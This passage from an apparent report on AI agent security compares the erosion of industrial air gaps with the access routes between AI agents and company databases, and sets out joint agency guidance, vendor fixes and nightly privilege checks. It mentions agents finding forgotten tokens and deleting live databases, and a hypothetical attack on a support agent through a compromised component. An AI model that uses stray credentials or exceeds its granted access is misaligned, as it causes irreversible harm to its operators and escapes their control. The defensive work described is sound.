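*ToolGuardian* (2026) similarly describes checking a single call as easy and checking combinations of calls as harder. The main burden was writing the rules, with exceptions for legitimate work, rather than running the checks. A company that adds tools every month has to keep writing new rules.

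### What happened to air gaps

Operators of industrial plants similarly kept the networks that controlled machinery apart from office networks, then connected them so that managers could see production figures and suppliers could maintain equipment remotely. In 2011 Sean McGurk, who ran the US Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity centre, told Congress that in hundreds of assessments at private companies, assessors had never found an operations network fully separate from the business network. They found 11 direct connections on average, and as many as 250 in extreme cases.

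In January 2003, one such connection let the Slammer worm, a program that spread itself between computers, into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The connection was a contractor's line that bypassed the plant's firewall, which would have blocked the worm. As with Railway's API, the safeguard did not cover every route. The worm disabled a safety display for nearly five hours, but the reactor was already shut down.

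Even networks with no outside connection were vulnerable. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, could travel on USB drives that people carried between computers.

The comparison has limits. A plant can run without a link to the office, so its operator can at least try to remove every connection. The support agent can't do its job without some route to the orders, so the danger is more often that an approved route comes to allow too much access. An agent may also go looking for a forgotten token during an ordinary task, while a forgotten modem does nothing until somebody uses it. Checking is easier for the retailer, though, because a program can list a database account's permissions every night, while a plant operator might have to walk through the building to find an unrecorded cable.

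McGurk's figures come from sites that his department assessed, not from a random sample of industry, and nobody has published a comparable survey of the routes between AI agents and production databases. The history is good evidence that useful connections accumulate, but it doesn't show how many the retailer has.

### The advice of six agencies

On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents from six cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the guidance, which is also the source of the purchasing example, the agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and giving them more access in stages as experience grows.

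One of its hypothetical cases, in which several weaknesses make one another worse, closely resembles the retailer's. A company's agent sorts support tickets and looks up account information. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier without carefully reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at startup. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent relies on stored permission decisions, the attacker can use sensitive account functions without a new check, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

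The guidance advises organisations to record every change to an agent's privileges and regularly audit those privileges for drift. People who design or operate the system should decide when an action needs human approval, and the agent shouldn't be able to change its own privileges. Until standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

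Read strictly, this would rule out the support agent, which handles personal data and pays out money. One objection, which has some evidence behind it, is that limits this strict remove most of the reason to have an agent. Schneider and colleagues' default rules blocked most combinations of policies, and agents are useful largely because they combine tools. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, though they may differ from other customers in other ways. Kevin Walsh of the US Government Accountability Office said in GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* that defenders will have to use agents because attackers do, which makes it important to choose the right guardrails.

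The objection is stronger against a blanket ban on sensitive tasks than against narrow permissions. An agent that can see one customer's orders and refund a $40 lamp to the original card can still do most of a support clerk's routine work. The agencies' plan for gradual access allows for some narrow permissions, but they don't specify how much evidence would justify each step.

In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice after an incident and recommended having a person approve agents' actions. The finding that people refuse so few dangerous commands casts doubt on this recommendation, unless the requests are rare and clear enough to read.

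### Platforms that tightened separation

Vendors have also strengthened separations. Railway closed the gap in its API within about a week of the PocketOS deletion, and Replit separated development databases from live ones after Lemkin lost his live database. Railway's MCP server lets users choose which projects an agent can reach and issues short-lived tokens, so users have no permanent token to leave in a file. Anthropic's auto mode ignores standing rules that would let an agent run almost any command.

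These are substantial improvements because a safer default protects customers who never read the documentation. But each came after a public failure and mainly addressed that failure. Six months after Railway fixed its deletion path, the October attacker found a build credential that worked where it shouldn't have. Railway then cancelled the credential, restricted which services its build servers could reach, and invalidated every user's sessions and tokens.

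### Checks that detect erosion

A company that waits for an incident will find only the weaknesses that somebody has already exploited. The retailer can look for them earlier by testing its database as it is now, not as the design describes it. If the support agent's account should only read, this PostgreSQL query should return no tables:

```sql
SELECT c.oid::regclass
FROM pg_class c
WHERE c.relkind IN ('r', 'p')
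  AND has_table_privilege('support_agent', c.oid,
      'INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, TRUNCATE');
```

The retailer should run the query every night and after every change to the database's structure, because a new table may come with permissions that nobody reviewed. A second list should show what the account can read, so that a new table of staff salaries doesn't go unnoticed. The query doesn't cover views, permissions on single columns, or functions that run with their owner's permissions, so these need separate checks.

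Permission lists can be misleading, so the retailer should also test whether forbidden actions are blocked. A test program can log in the way the agent does and, during one customer's session, request an order belonging to a different, invented customer. It can also try to delete a test order or refund the same test lamp twice. If any attempt succeeds, the program should alert staff and suspend the agent.

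To trace the routes to its database, the retailer lists every account that can log in, every place that stores the account's password, and every program that can use the account. The list has to include dashboards, APIs, deployment scripts, backup systems and other agents. Staff then try the same forbidden action through each route. At Railway, deleting a test volume from the dashboard and again through the API would have shown that only one of them delayed the deletion. Trying the build credential on other internal systems, as the attacker did in October, would have shown where it worked.

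A program can also search the same map for dangerous combinations of tools, which open a path from private data to an outside address, and repeat the search whenever somebody adds a tool. The measure to watch is whether any path is open, because data can still get out when 89% of them are blocked.

Expiring credentials remove access that everyone has forgotten. If Crane's token had lasted an hour, it would probably have expired before the agent found it. The agencies recommend both expiry and granting access to high-impact actions only when it is needed. If a script automatically renews an account-wide token, the original problem remains, so each renewal should require a current task and grant only the access that task needs.

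Staff also have to confirm that old credentials have stopped working. Datta warns that creating a new connection password for Prisma's service doesn't disable the old one, so a company could replace a leaked password and still be exposed to anyone who has it. A nightly program can try each retired credential and report any that still opens the database. "Always allow" rules need an end date, because the person who clicked the button may not remember what it permitted.
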